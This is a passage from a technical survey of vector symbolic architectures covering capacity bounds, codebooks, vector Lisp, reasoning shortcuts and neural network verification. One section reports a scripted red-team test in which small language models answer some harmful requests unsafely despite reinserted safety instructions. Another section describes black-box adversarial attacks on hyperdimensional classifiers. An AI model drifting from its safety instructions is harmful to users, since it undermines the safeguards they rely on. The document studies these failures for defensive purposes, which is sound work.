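| Stored symbols (*k*) | √(*D*/4*k*) | Chance of error per symbol | Expected errors in 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.07 | 8 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
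| 100 | 5.00 | 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.0003 |
| 200 | 3.54 | 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 13 |

The normal curve is an approximation, so the table is not quite a proof. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of coin flips can stray from its average, gives a rigorous version: the chance of error per symbol is at most e<sup>−*D*/8*k*</sup>. To get all *K* symbols in the codebook right, except with probability *δ*, it is therefore enough to have

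*D* ≥ 8*k* ln(*K*/*δ*)

This inequality has the same form as the theorem above, with a constant of 8. For 50 stored symbols and a one-in-a-million chance of any error, it requires about 8,300 dimensions, so 10,000 is more than enough. The proved bound is somewhat loose. For 500 stored symbols, it allows up to 82 expected errors, but the actual number is about 13.

Measured capacities agree with this theory, though "capacity" can mean something much weaker than reliable retrieval. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, studied how many vectors a bundle can hold in the Semantic Pointer Architecture, which they wanted to use to encode driving scenes. They counted a vector as recognisable if its similarity to the bundle was above 2/√*D*, and found that about 50, 100 and 200 vectors fit in 256, 512 and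 1,024 dimensions. The theory predicts 64, 128 and 256, because a member of a bundle of *n* vectors has a similarity to it of about 1/√*n*, which falls to the threshold when *n* is *D*/4. Close to that limit, however, the system would miss about 40% of the stored vectors. With a codebook of 1,000 symbols and the one-half threshold, 1,024 dimensions hold only about 14 symbols if the designer wants at most a 1% chance of an error.

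### When someone else chooses the set

The probabilities in the table are over the random draw of the codebook. A designer draws the codebook once and then uses it for years. If the codebook gives a wrong answer for some set of 50 symbols, it will give the same wrong answer every time that set is used. The calculation also assumes that whoever chooses the set has not looked at the codebook.

A worst-case guarantee needs neither assumption. Once the codebook exists, the designer can compare all 499,500 pairs of vectors and find the largest similarity in magnitude, which is typically about 0.05 for 1,000 random vectors in 10,000 dimensions. With *k* symbols stored, a symbol outside the set then scores at most 0.05*k*, and a stored symbol scores at least 1 − 0.05(*k* − 1). The first score stays below one half and the second above it as long as *k* is at most nine. With ten stored symbols, a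 symbol outside the set could reach the threshold.

So the same codebook can hold 50 symbols with almost no chance of error, but only nine if error must be impossible. The limit drops to nine because it has to cover the case in which every stored vector has the maximum similarity to the same unstored vector, which hardly ever happens in a random codebook.

With more computation, the designer can certify sets larger than nine. For each symbol, the designer adds up its *k* largest similarities to the others. If the total is below one half for every symbol, no set of *k* can produce a false match. A similar check on the most negative similarities rules out missed symbols. For a typical random codebook, this should certify sets of about 16. It takes a thousand sorts, while testing every set of that size individually would take more than 10<sup>34</sup> tests.

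The other option is to use more dimensions. There are about 10<sup>85</sup> ways to choose 50 symbols from 1,000, and treating each as a separate query in the formula above raises the requirement from 8,300 dimensions to about 87,000. Except with probability one in a million, a codebook of that size would be correct for every set of 50, including sets an adversary picked after studying it. In general, the dimension needed grows roughly in proportion to *k* for ordinary use and to *k*² against such an adversary.

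All these figures assume that the vectors are drawn independently at random. A designer can arrange this for abstract symbols, but not for vectors produced by a trained network.

### Exact retrieval or a fixed size

The tensor products that Smolensky proposed have no such errors if the role vectors are exactly orthogonal, because the other stored pairs then contribute zero when the system retrieves a filler. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) compares tensors with a VSA for 1,000 parse trees (diagrams of sentence structure), each five levels deep, using vectors of 128 numbers. A tensor would need 128<sup>5</sup>, or about 34 billion, numbers. A VSA would need only 128, but the signal would be about 0.36 times as strong as the noise.

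A better choice of vectors cannot avoid this trade-off. Under the Welch bound, which Pence and colleagues cite, *N* vectors of length 1 in *D* dimensions have an average squared similarity of at least (*N* − *D*)/(*D*(*N* − 1)) when *N* is larger than *D*. A designer could make the 1,000 symbols in the earlier example orthogonal, since there are 10,000 dimensions. But binding every pair of them gives 499,500 further vectors, whose typical similarity must be at least 0.0099, compared with 0.01 for random vectors.

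Pence and colleagues propose a compromise in which each filler consists of *p* short vectors of *d* numbers. To store a filler, the system removes from each short vector any part that overlaps with the roles, then combines the results in a tensor of *d<sup>p</sup>* numbers, whatever the depth of the structure. They prove that for random fillers the noise from *N* stored items has a standard deviation of √((*N* − 1)/*d<sup>p</sup>*), about the same as in a VSA with *d<sup>p</sup>* dimensions, but the codebook entries are smaller. With *d* = 128 and *p* = 2, the memory has 16,384 numbers and each codebook entry has only 256. However, the system can no longer unbind, so it has to check every filler in the codebook to find out which one is present. Cleanup does that anyway, so this may not be much of a loss.

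The choice of binding operation affects what a designer can prove, even among fixed-size VSAs. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) compares eleven variants, including the six below.

| Variant | Entries of a symbol's vector | Binding | Exact unbinding of a single pair? | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-I | +1 or −1 | Multiply entries | Yes | No |
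| MAP-C | Any number from −1 to 1 | Multiply entries | No | No |
| Binary spatter code | 0 or 1 | Exclusive-or | Yes | No |
| Holographic reduced representation (HRR) | Normally distributed numbers | Circular convolution | Only with unitary roles | No |
| Fourier HRR | Complex numbers of magnitude 1 | Add their angles | Yes | No |
| MBAT | Normally distributed numbers | Multiply by a matrix | Yes | Yes |

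MAP-I and MAP-C both bind a filler by multiplying it by another vector, and retrieve it by multiplying by that vector again. This recovers the filler exactly only if every entry of the vector is +1 or −1, as in MAP-I. In MAP-C the squares of the entries vary between 0 and 1, which distorts the filler even when the system has stored nothing else.

Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, ran into a similar problem with Plate's circular convolution. Plate's theory predicts that the number of pairs a vector can hold grows in proportion to its dimension, but unmodified holographic vectors did not scale this way, and Ganesan and colleagues had difficulty using more than ten pairs. They fixed this by rescaling the vectors to make them unitary. Capacity then grew linearly, and the system could answer queries accurately with up to 100 times as many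 pairs.

This may not count against Plate's theory. The test Ganesan and colleagues describe uses the exact inverse, which divides by each Fourier component and so greatly amplifies noise wherever a component is close to zero. Plate recommended the approximate inverse for this reason. They also report scores near 1 for stored pairs and near 0 for absent ones with 1,024 pairs in only 256 dimensions. The noise in a single such query has a standard deviation of about 2, so these scores can only be averages over many queries.

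### Codebooks with guaranteed recovery

Choosing a codebook's vectors at random is convenient, but a designer who wants worst-case guarantees can construct the codebook instead. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (Deng and Raviv, 2025) does this with error-correcting codes, which protect data from noise.

The construction has two layers. The outer layer, a Reed-Solomon code, represents each object as a polynomial with *K* coefficients and lists its values at *N* points. The coefficients and values belong to a finite field, a number system with only *N* elements. The inner layer replaces each value with a column of an *N*-by-*N* Hadamard matrix, whose columns are exactly orthogonal. The result is a vector of *N*² entries in *N* blocks.

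Any two of these vectors have identical blocks where their polynomials have the same value, and orthogonal blocks, which add nothing to the similarity, everywhere else. Two different polynomials with *K* coefficients can agree at no more than *K* − 1 points, so the similarity between their vectors is never more than (*K* − 1)/*N*. With *N* = 128 and *K* = 3, the codebook has about 2.1 million vectors of 16,384 entries, and no two have a similarity above 0.016. Among the same number of independent random vectors, the largest similarity would be about 0.057.

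A worst-case calculation like the one that gave nine symbols now covers 32. Deng and Raviv go further with an algorithm that recovers every object in a bundle, without comparing the bundle to the whole codebook:

1. For each block, multiply by the Hadamard matrix, divide by *N* and round to whole numbers. This gives a histogram of how many of the stored polynomials have each possible value at that point.
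2. Find the polynomials that fit all the histograms. An existing decoding algorithm produces a list of candidates that contains all the right ones, and a count of how many histograms each candidate fits eliminates the rest.

Without noise, the algorithm recovers up to (*N* − 1)/(*K* − 1) different objects, rounded down, which is 63 in this example. Deng and Raviv show with a small case that no algorithm can always do better. With *N* = 7 and *K* = 2, the polynomials are straight lines and the limit is six. Seven horizontal lines take each of the seven values exactly once at every point, and so do seven parallel sloping lines. The two bundles have the same histograms, so no algorithm can tell them apart.

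The guarantee also covers noise. Rounding removes the noise in a block if the noise vector is shorter than √*N*/2, and the second step tolerates a limited number of blocks that are still wrong. With 100 blocks, ten of them wrong by a small amount, the algorithm can recover about 80 different objects when *K* is 2 and about 10 when *K* is 8. The guarantee is worst-case because it holds for every combination of objects and all noise within these limits.

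The code also solves the factoring problem, which resonator networks address by repeated guessing without a guarantee of success. If colours and shapes take their vectors from separate parts of the code, solving a set of linear equations recovers a colour and a shape from their product.

Deng and Raviv acknowledge that larger values of *K* allow more objects in the codebook but fewer in a bundle, and that at high values of *K* random linear codes fit more vectors into the same length for a given similarity. Another drawback is that the designers of the Semantic Pointer Architecture want similar images to have similar vectors, whereas the code makes all of its vectors dissimilar.

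### Errors in the neurons

Building these operations from neurons adds another source of error. In the Neural Engineering Framework, every group of neurons computes a least-squares approximation. *Distortion* is the error that would remain if the neurons fired perfectly steadily, and spiking adds random noise. *Neuromorphic NEF-Based Inverse Kinematics and PID Control* states that distortion falls roughly as 1/*n*² for *n* neurons. *Optimizing Semantic Pointer Representations for Symbol-Like Processing in Spiking Neural Networks* (Gosmann and Eliasmith, 2016) uses a slower rate, 1/*n*, for the mean squared error of a spiking group. At that rate, halving the typical error takes four times as many neurons.

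The number of neurons needed also depends on how the designer divides up a vector. If a single group of neurons represents all *D* dimensions, the number has to grow with *D*² to keep the total error constant. If each dimension has its own group, it only has to grow with *D*. Going from 64 dimensions to 512 would then take 8 times as many neurons instead of 64 times.

Gosmann and Eliasmith also improved the fit by choosing a better range of values for it to cover. In a vector of length 1 with 512 dimensions, a typical entry is only about 0.04, so a fit over the whole range from −1 to 1 wastes most of its accuracy on values that almost never occur. The better range made the typical error 2.3 to 4.6 times smaller for storing a vector, 1.4 to 1.8 times smaller for circular convolution and up to about 25 times smaller for dot products. They estimate that a memory model with 92,250 neurons would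 otherwise have needed at least 260,000.

For circular convolution, though, the improvement came with a long tail of larger errors. Occasionally a vector has a few unusually large entries that fall outside the new range, and the neurons represent them badly. This is a sensible tradeoff for a brain model, where average performance matters, but it makes a worst-case guarantee harder to get. Errors also build up over successive operations. In the same memory model, information passes through 11 of these groups. If each added an independent error of the same size, the total would be about 3.3 times the error of one group.

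These scaling rules describe average error. For some small parts, a designer may also be able to prove a limit on the largest error. When a group represents a single number, its output at steady firing rates is a known function of one variable, so the designer could check it at closely spaced points and bound the error between them. Accounting for spiking noise would still require a probabilistic argument.

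### Laws for whole programs

The bounds so far cover single operations. To prove something about a longer computation, a designer needs laws that hold for any symbols. In *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) built a version of the programming language Lisp whose data and programs are all vectors.

Everything in Lisp is either a basic symbol or a pair. The function CONS makes a pair, CAR returns its left half and CDR returns its right half. A list is a pair of its first item and the rest of the list, and a program is itself a list. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly define the vector versions as

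CONS(*a*, *b*) = L ⊛ *a* + R ⊛ *b* + *φ*, scaled to length 1

CAR(*c*) = cleanup of *c* unbound with L

CDR(*c*) = cleanup of *c* unbound with R

where L and R are fixed roles and *φ* marks the vector as a pair. CONS also adds *a* and *b* to the cleanup memory, so that CAR and CDR can find them later. To define a function, the programmer writes a list of its parameters and its body, and the interpreter substitutes the arguments for the parameters.

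The vector Lisp gets its computational power from recursion and a cleanup memory that can keep growing. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly instead argue that it can perform any computation because it forms a *Cartesian closed category*, a structure in which one can combine any two objects into a pair, treat functions as objects and apply them. Forming such a category is not enough, because finite sets and the functions between them also form one, and they cannot express an unbounded computation.

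A program proved correct in ordinary Lisp also gives the right result in the vector version, unless one of its cleanups fails. This is because the vector version satisfies Lisp's central law, CAR(CONS(*a*, *b*)) = *a*, whenever cleanup finds the right entry. If a run uses a million cleanups and each fails with probability at most 10<sup>−12</sup>, the chance of any failure is at most one in a million, even if the failures are not independent.

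That 10<sup>−12</sup> is hard to establish because the vectors in the cleanup memory are not random. Two lists that differ only in their first item share two of the three terms in CONS, so their similarity is about 2/3. If they differ only in their second item, it is about 8/9, and the gap between the similarity and 1 keeps shrinking by a factor of three with each later position. Suppose the memory holds two lists that differ only in their fifth item, and the program retrieves one of them from inside a larger pair. With 1,000 dimensions and unitary roles, cleanup would return the wrong list about 15% of the time. Reducing that to one in a million would take about 22,000 dimensions. So the designer has to bound how similar the expressions the program might store can be to each other, as well as the number of steps.

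Cleanup is also slow, since a simple version compares its input with every item in memory. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly consider modern Hopfield networks, a type of neural memory with much greater capacity, but adding an item requires further training, which may disturb the items already stored.

Arithmetic can do without cleanup. In the original vector Lisp, the number five was an empty list nested five deep, and addition meant unwrapping one number while wrapping the other. Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, replace this with a *residue* code, which represents a whole number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, the moduli. The code for *x* is a fixed vector of complex numbers, *z*, with every entry raised to the power *x*. Since *z<sup>x</sup>* times *z<sup>y</sup>* is *z*<sup>*x*+*y*</sup>, multiplying two codes entry by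 entry adds the numbers:

code(*x*) ⊙ code(*y*) = code(*x* + *y*)

Apart from rounding in the computer, this law is exact in any dimension, but it applies to remainders. With moduli 3, 5 and 7, the code can distinguish 105 numbers, so 100 + 10 gives 5. Hanley and colleagues define division as multiplication by a modular inverse, which agrees with ordinary division only when the answer is a whole number. Here, 7 divided by 2 is 56, because twice 56 is 112, which leaves the same remainders as 7. A proof about ordinary arithmetic would also have to show that the program's numbers always stay within the range and that its divisions always have whole-number answers.

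Explicit formulas also make some mistakes easy to find. Hanley and colleagues add a fixed tag to each code to mark it as an integer. Their published formula for subtraction negates a number by taking the complex conjugate of its whole vector, including the tag. It then subtracts the original tag, which generally doesn't match the conjugated one. A reader can see this from the algebra without running the program.

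Each of these systems has its own definitions and proofs. In *Developing a Foundation of Vector Symbolic Architectures Using Category Theory*, Shaw, Furlong and colleagues (2025) are working on a common foundation, so that a theorem could apply to every VSA that obeys certain laws. In a thesis, Shaw (2026) calls this work the first attempt to formalise VSAs with category theory. The formalisation covers binding and bundling, two of the three main components of a VSA, and meets two of Shaw's three requirements. It also includes a proof in favour of entry-by-entry operations. Laws of this kind can establish that two programs have the same meaning. A guarantee for a running program would still need the capacity bounds, because how often cleanup fails depends on the dimension and on what is in memory.

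## Which failures do those proofs leave uncovered?

### Vectors from a trained network

The capacity theorems assume that every vector is drawn independently at random. But designers who want a system to handle real words or images often take the vectors from a trained network. A text encoder, for example, turns words with related meanings into similar vectors, called embeddings, which is useful but breaks the assumption. Even unrelated words can have fairly similar embeddings, because embeddings from language models tend to crowd into a narrow cone.

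Leonhart (2026), in *Sutra*, measured how much this matters. Sutra is a programming language whose programs compile into VSA operations on the embeddings of a network with frozen weights. The tests used three text encoders and a protein sequence model, each with a codebook of 84 entries. In each of ten trials, Leonhart bound several fillers to roles, bundled the pairs and tried to retrieve the fillers. The tests compared binding by elementwise multiplication with *rotation binding*, which gives each role a random orthogonal matrix. Multiplying a filler by this matrix changes its direction but not its length, and multiplying the result by the transpose recovers the filler exactly.

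| Encoder (dimensions) | Elementwise, 8 pairs | Rotation, 8 pairs | Elementwise, 48 pairs | Rotation, 48 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text (768) | 87.5% | 100% | 48.3% | 93.3% |
| all-minilm (384) | 7.5% | 100% | 1.7% | 42.3% |
| mxbai-embed-large (1,024) | 2.5% | 100% | 1.0% | 72.1% |
| ESM-2, proteins (320) | 28.7% | 100% | 4.2% | 44.2% |

On one text encoder, elementwise binding of eight pairs scored barely above the 1.2% expected from guessing. We can think of each embedding as a part that nearly all words share plus a part of its own. Multiplying embeddings entry by entry gives products that also share a part. When one pair is retrieved, the leftovers from the other seven therefore reinforce one another instead of pointing in random directions, and they resemble many codebook entries at once. Elementwise binding did best on nomic-embed-text and ESM-2, the two encoders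 for which Leonhart had first subtracted the average embedding.

Rotation binding sends each leftover in its own random direction, whatever the embeddings look like, so this part of the theory applies again. But it can't make the codebook entries less similar. If two fillers have similarity *s*, telling them apart takes about 1/(1 − *s*) times as many dimensions as if they were orthogonal, or 3.3 times when *s* is 0.7. For a fixed codebook, the designer can measure the largest similarity and use it in a bound.

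Rotation binding requires a whole matrix for each role. With 1,024 dimensions, that is about a million numbers instead of 1,024, and each binding takes about a million multiplications. Queries are also less flexible, because finding an item's position means trying every role's matrix, whereas circular convolution needs only a single unbinding.

Retrieval also fails in deeply nested structures. Leonhart put a filler in a bundle of four, bound that bundle into another bundle of four, and so on. On the three text encoders, retrieval was perfect at one and two levels, fell to between 5% and 20% at four, and was at chance by eight. Random vectors would not do much better, because each bundle of four halves the signal. After eight levels the similarity is 1/256, or about 0.004, while the noise in 768 dimensions is about 0.036. For the signal to be five times the noise, the vectors would need about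 1.6 million dimensions.

Cleanup between steps is the usual remedy, but in this test, cleanup after every unbinding reduced accuracy at two levels from 100% to 10% or less. According to Leonhart, cleanup had turned mild noise into a confident wrong answer that the next step could not correct. The test's design suggests, more specifically, that cleanup failed because the codebook held only single words. Unbinding the outer level gives the inner bundle, which cleanup then had to replace with a word. Cleanup can help only if the memory also stores the intermediate structures. The vector version of Lisp stores them, but its memory keeps growing and contains many similar entries.

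### A retrieved instruction may have no effect

Even if retrieval works perfectly, the proof doesn't cover what the rest of the system does with the result. One example is a proposal for keeping language models safe in long conversations, since some models follow their original instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *Holographic Invariant Storage* (Scrivens, 2026) proposes storing a safety instruction as a vector outside the conversation, then recovering it and reinserting it when needed.

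The system represents the instruction as a vector *V* of 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1, and binds it to a random key *K* to get *H* = *K* ⊙ *V*. It encodes the conversation so far as another ±1 vector, *N*, and treats it as noise. To recover the instruction, it adds *H* and *N*, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies by *K*.

The theorem gives the similarity between the recovered vector and *V*. If *N* is random and independent of *H*, the two agree in about half of their *D* entries. Where they agree, the sum is +2 or −2, and its sign is the correct entry of *H*. Where they disagree, the sum is 0 and stays 0. If they agree in *A* entries, the result has a dot product of *A* with *H* and a length of √*A*, while *H* has a length of √*D*. The similarity is therefore

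*A* / (√*A* × √*D*) = √(*A*/*D*) ≈ √(1/2) ≈ 0.707

Multiplying by *K* flips the same signs in both vectors, so the recovered vector has this similarity to *V*. In 1,000 simulated trials, the similarity averaged 0.7072. Unrelated vectors have a similarity of about 0.01, so cleanup is almost certain to find the right instruction.

The conversation's length doesn't affect this result, because the system always scales the noise to the length of *H*. But the system keeps clean copies of *H* and *K* and adds the noise itself. Multiplying the clean copies would give *V* exactly. Scrivens considers a similar objection, that a lookup table could supply the text directly, and replies that the method also measures how far the conversation has drifted and lets an engineer calculate in advance how many instructions will fit. With three instructions stored together, for example, each has a similarity of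 about 0.47. The drift measure is less convincing, because in a 50-turn simulation it indicated that the instruction was needed at every turn, which gave no information about when to act.

Scrivens then tested the method on four language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, running 30 trials for each model under each of six conditions, or 720 in total. Every trial used the same script of 30 turns, 14 of which asked for something harmful. A keyword search classified the replies as safe or unsafe.

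| Safe replies to harmful requests | Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) | Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen-2.5 (3 billion) | Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 78% | 69% | 88% | 99.5% |
| Holographic storage | 84% | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Reminder every four turns | 82% | 73% | 88% | 99.5% |
| Reminders at random turns | 82% | 77% | 88% | 99.3% |

Holographic storage produced its largest gain on the 2-billion-parameter model, with a *p*-value of 0.013. But Scrivens had compared each of five methods against no reminder, and correcting for this raised the *p*-value to 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between holographic storage and a plain timer was well within chance, although the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. The largest model already scored so close to 100% that no method could help much.

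Even with holographic storage, Gemma gave an unsafe reply to about 16% of the harmful requests and Llama to about 27%. Scrivens says the method guarantees that the instruction is retrieved, but not that the model obeys it, since the recovered instruction competes for the model's attention like any other text. The proof stops where the instruction enters the trained network. In a system that is hand-composed throughout, the designer also specifies what happens to a retrieved symbol, so the proof can in principle continue into the next part.

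### Correct rules, wrong concepts

A similar gap exists at the input. In a *neuro-symbolic* system, a trained network typically turns an image into concepts, such as digits, and the system then applies fixed rules to them to get an answer. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually train the network only on the final answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a failure that this can cause, called a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the system gives accurate answers and obeys its rules but its concepts are wrong.

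An example in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows how this happens. A network sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums, and the system's rule for adding digits is correct. The training data contain four sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

This gives four equations for five unknowns, the values the network assigns to images of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If it reads a 6 as *t*, the equations force it to read 0 as 6 − *t*, 4 as 10 − *t*, 8 as *t* + 2 and 2 as 8 − *t*. Any whole number *t* from 1 to 6 gives valid digits. The intended solution is *t* = 6, but *t* = 1 also gives five different digits:

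| Image shows | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Shortcut reading | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The shortcut gets every training sum right: 5 + 1 = 6, 9 + 1 = 10, 7 + 3 = 10 and 9 + 3 = 12. More images of the same pairs can't reveal the mistake, and neither can adding 0 + 8 = 8, because every solution satisfies that too. Networks in the paper's experiments often learned one of the unintended solutions.

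A proof that the system adds correctly still holds, but it covers the symbols and not the images. The mistake appears when someone reuses the network for another task. Given a 4 and a 6 to multiply, the system would compute 9 × 1 and output 9. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports experiments in which shortcut concepts failed at multiplication.

Marconato and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops every time, even if the training data include every combination of pedestrians and lights. But if an engineer reused the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road. Formal verification doesn't remove this danger. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian"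 concept is active, but if that concept actually detects red lights, the proof only shows that the car stops for red lights.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) proves that final answers are not enough in general to identify the correct concepts. This may not matter if a system will only ever do the task it learned, since its answers are as accurate as those of a system with the right concepts. Developers can also avoid some shortcuts. In the digit example, labelling the images of just one digit would be enough, because one known value determines the other four. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 would also work. Another option is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts in different ways. But Marconato and colleagues say that finding effective remedies that don't need many labels is still an open problem.

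### Attacks on hyperdimensional classifiers

Labels don't make perception reliable against someone who is trying to fool it. Classifiers built from VSA operations are a good test of this because their whole calculation is explicit. A typical classifier for handwritten digits has a random vector for each of the 784 pixel positions and a vector for each brightness level. To encode an image, it binds each position's vector to the vector for the brightness there, bundles the 784 results and rounds the entries to +1 or −1. It then bundles the encoded training images of each digit into a class vector, and assigns a new image to the digit whose class vector is closest to the image's own vector.

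*Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers* (Yang and Ren, 2020) describes an attack on a classifier of this kind with 10,000 dimensions. The attacker could see only the classifier's answer and the distance from the image to each class, not its vectors. The attack made small random changes to an image, kept and combined the versions that came closest to a wrong class, and repeated this until the answer changed. It then undid as much of the change as possible. The attack succeeded on 78% of 2,000 images that the classifier had originally got right. It typically changed about 100 of the 784 pixels, and in one case only nine. The median number of queries was below 5,000.

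A simpler attack also works. *HDTest* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used random noise and small shifts to produce about 400 misleading images a minute on an ordinary computer, against a classifier with about 90% accuracy. Shifting the whole image by about four pixels was enough on average. This is partly because the position vectors are all unrelated, so the classifier has no information about which pixels are neighbours, and a slightly shifted digit can have a very different encoding.

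Hyperdimensional classifiers tolerate random hardware errors well because the information is spread evenly over thousands of entries. Yang and Ren stress that this doesn't protect against an attacker, who chooses changes deliberately. The capacity theorems don't cover such attacks either, because they show that cleanup finds the closest stored vector, but not that the closest class is the digit a person would see.

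Yang and Ren tried two defences. When they added the misleading images to the training data, about half of those images still fooled the new classifier. When they drew new random vectors and trained again, fewer than 10% did. Both tests reused the old images, but an attacker could search for new ones. In *HDXplore*, Thapa, Ma and Jiao (2021) found thousands of mistakes by comparing several hyperdimensional models with each other. Retraining on these mistakes raised accuracy by up to 9% but did not give any guarantee.

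The explicit formula does make one kind of guarantee easier to get. Without rounding, the score for each class is a sum with one term per pixel. For a particular image, the designer can calculate how much changing each pixel could reduce the correct class's lead over each other class. If the ten largest reductions add up to less than the lead for every other class, no change to ten pixels can cause a misclassification of that image. The calculation identifies the images that fail this check but doesn't protect them.

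### When the specification is wrong or missing

Everything so far assumes that the specification describes what people want. The driving rule above, a deliberately simple example from Marconato and colleagues, says in full that the car stops *if and only if* there is a pedestrian or a red light. A system that perceived pedestrians and lights perfectly and provably followed this rule would hit a fallen tree blocking the road, because the rule doesn't allow the car to stop for one.

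Verification checks a system against a specification, so it does not detect errors in the specification itself, whether the system is hand-composed or trained. If the rule omits fallen trees, either kind of system can satisfy it and still crash. Knowing more about a system's internal workings makes it easier to prove that the system follows the rule, but not to determine whether the rule is right.

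For many tasks, nobody has an exact specification. There is no formal definition of an image that shows an 8, so researchers prove a related property, such as that a classifier's answer stays the same when up to ten pixels change. A classifier that always answers 3 has this property. The main instruction in Scrivens's simulation was "Protect the user and ensure safety at all times." The vector that represents this sentence has an exact definition, and we can prove things about retrieving it. But without an exact account of which replies protect the user, we can't prove that any system follows the instruction, however its designers built it.

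Hand composition requires designers to specify each part, which may help them notice an omission, but correct parts do not guarantee a correct system. In Gayler's example of the little star and the red star, binding and bundling both worked as specified, yet the encoding did not distinguish two stars from one.

### Finding the faulty part

In all these cases, hand composition still makes it easier to find the cause of an error. If the digit system multiplies images of a 4 and a 6 and returns 9, an engineer can check the symbols that the network passed to the arithmetic. If they are 9 and 1, the arithmetic is correct and the network misread the images. Similarly, if a language model gives a harmful reply after the storage system has returned the right safety instruction, the fault is not in the storage system.

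An engineer can trace an error to one part of the system because each part has a stated job, so its output can be checked separately from the final answer. Someone still has to check the symbols against what they are supposed to represent, because a shortcut, in which wrong symbols lead to the right answer, can't be detected from the answers alone. If the error is in a trained part, such as the network that reads the digits, the engineer knows what that part should have produced but not which of its weights are responsible.

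## What can be proved about a trained network?

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can write down exactly what it computes as a formula made of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as ReLU, even if nobody knows what algorithm the network uses. Proving something about the network means proving it about this formula, which doesn't require knowing why training produced those weights. This is difficult because the formula can have millions of terms.

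### The verification problem

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the problem using two conditions. For a network that computes a function *f*, the condition *P* describes the inputs of interest and *Q* describes the acceptable outputs. The question is whether

for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) is true then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) is true.

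A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine whether every input that satisfies *P* gives an output that satisfies *Q*. It either proves that this is true, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

The oldest standard test for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses between four kinds of turn and "clear of conflict". One property the engineers wrote is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. For this property, *P* is a range for each measurement, and *Q* is a set of inequalities between the outputs.

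Much of the research concerns *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a particular input *x̂* make little difference to the output:

if ‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*, then ‖*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ *δ*

The bars denote distance, and *ε* and *δ* are small numbers. For an image classifier, the usual version is that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than *ε*.

### Putting bounds on two neurons

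The hand-composed network for finding the largest number compares *a* and *b* with two neurons, whose outputs add up to ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b*). Suppose *a* is between 4 and 6, *b* is between 3 and 5, and the specification is that the result never exceeds 6. We know this is true because the result is the larger of the two numbers, but a verifier can use only the formula.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, works out the range of each quantity in turn:

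- *a* − *b* is between 4 − 5 = −1 and 6 − 3 = 3, so ReLU(*a* − *b*) is between 0 and 3.
- *b* is always positive, so ReLU(*b*) is between 3 and 5.
- The result is between 0 + 3 = 3 and 3 + 5 = 8.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification. The result could be 8 only if *b* were 3 in one neuron and 5 in the other, and intervals don't record that both neurons use the same *b*.

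*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of this by bounding each neuron with straight lines. When *z* is between −1 and 3, ReLU(*z*) is never above the line 0.75*z* + 0.75, which joins the two ends of its graph. The result is therefore at most

0.75(*a* − *b*) + 0.75 + *b* = 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.75 ≤ 6.5

For the lower bound, ReLU(*z*) is never below the line *αz* for any slope *α* from 0 to 1, so the result is at least *αa* + (1 − *α*)*b*, which is at least 3 + *α*. A slope of 1 gives 4, the true minimum.

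The upper bound of 6.5 is still too high, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *a* − *b* is positive, the result is (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*, which is at most 6. Otherwise, the result is 0 + *b*, which is at most 5, so the proof is complete.

*Branch and bound* computes bounds, splits the problem into cases wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and then bounds each case. Once a verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming can settle that case exactly. For networks built only from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, this procedure always reaches an answer eventually, apart from rounding errors. It often needs few splits. In this example, ReLU(*b*) was always on, so only one of the two neurons needed splitting.

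α,β-CROWN won the field's latest annual competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The verifier combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors. The α refers to tuning the slopes, and the β to using the extra information from each split.

### Why the cost grows

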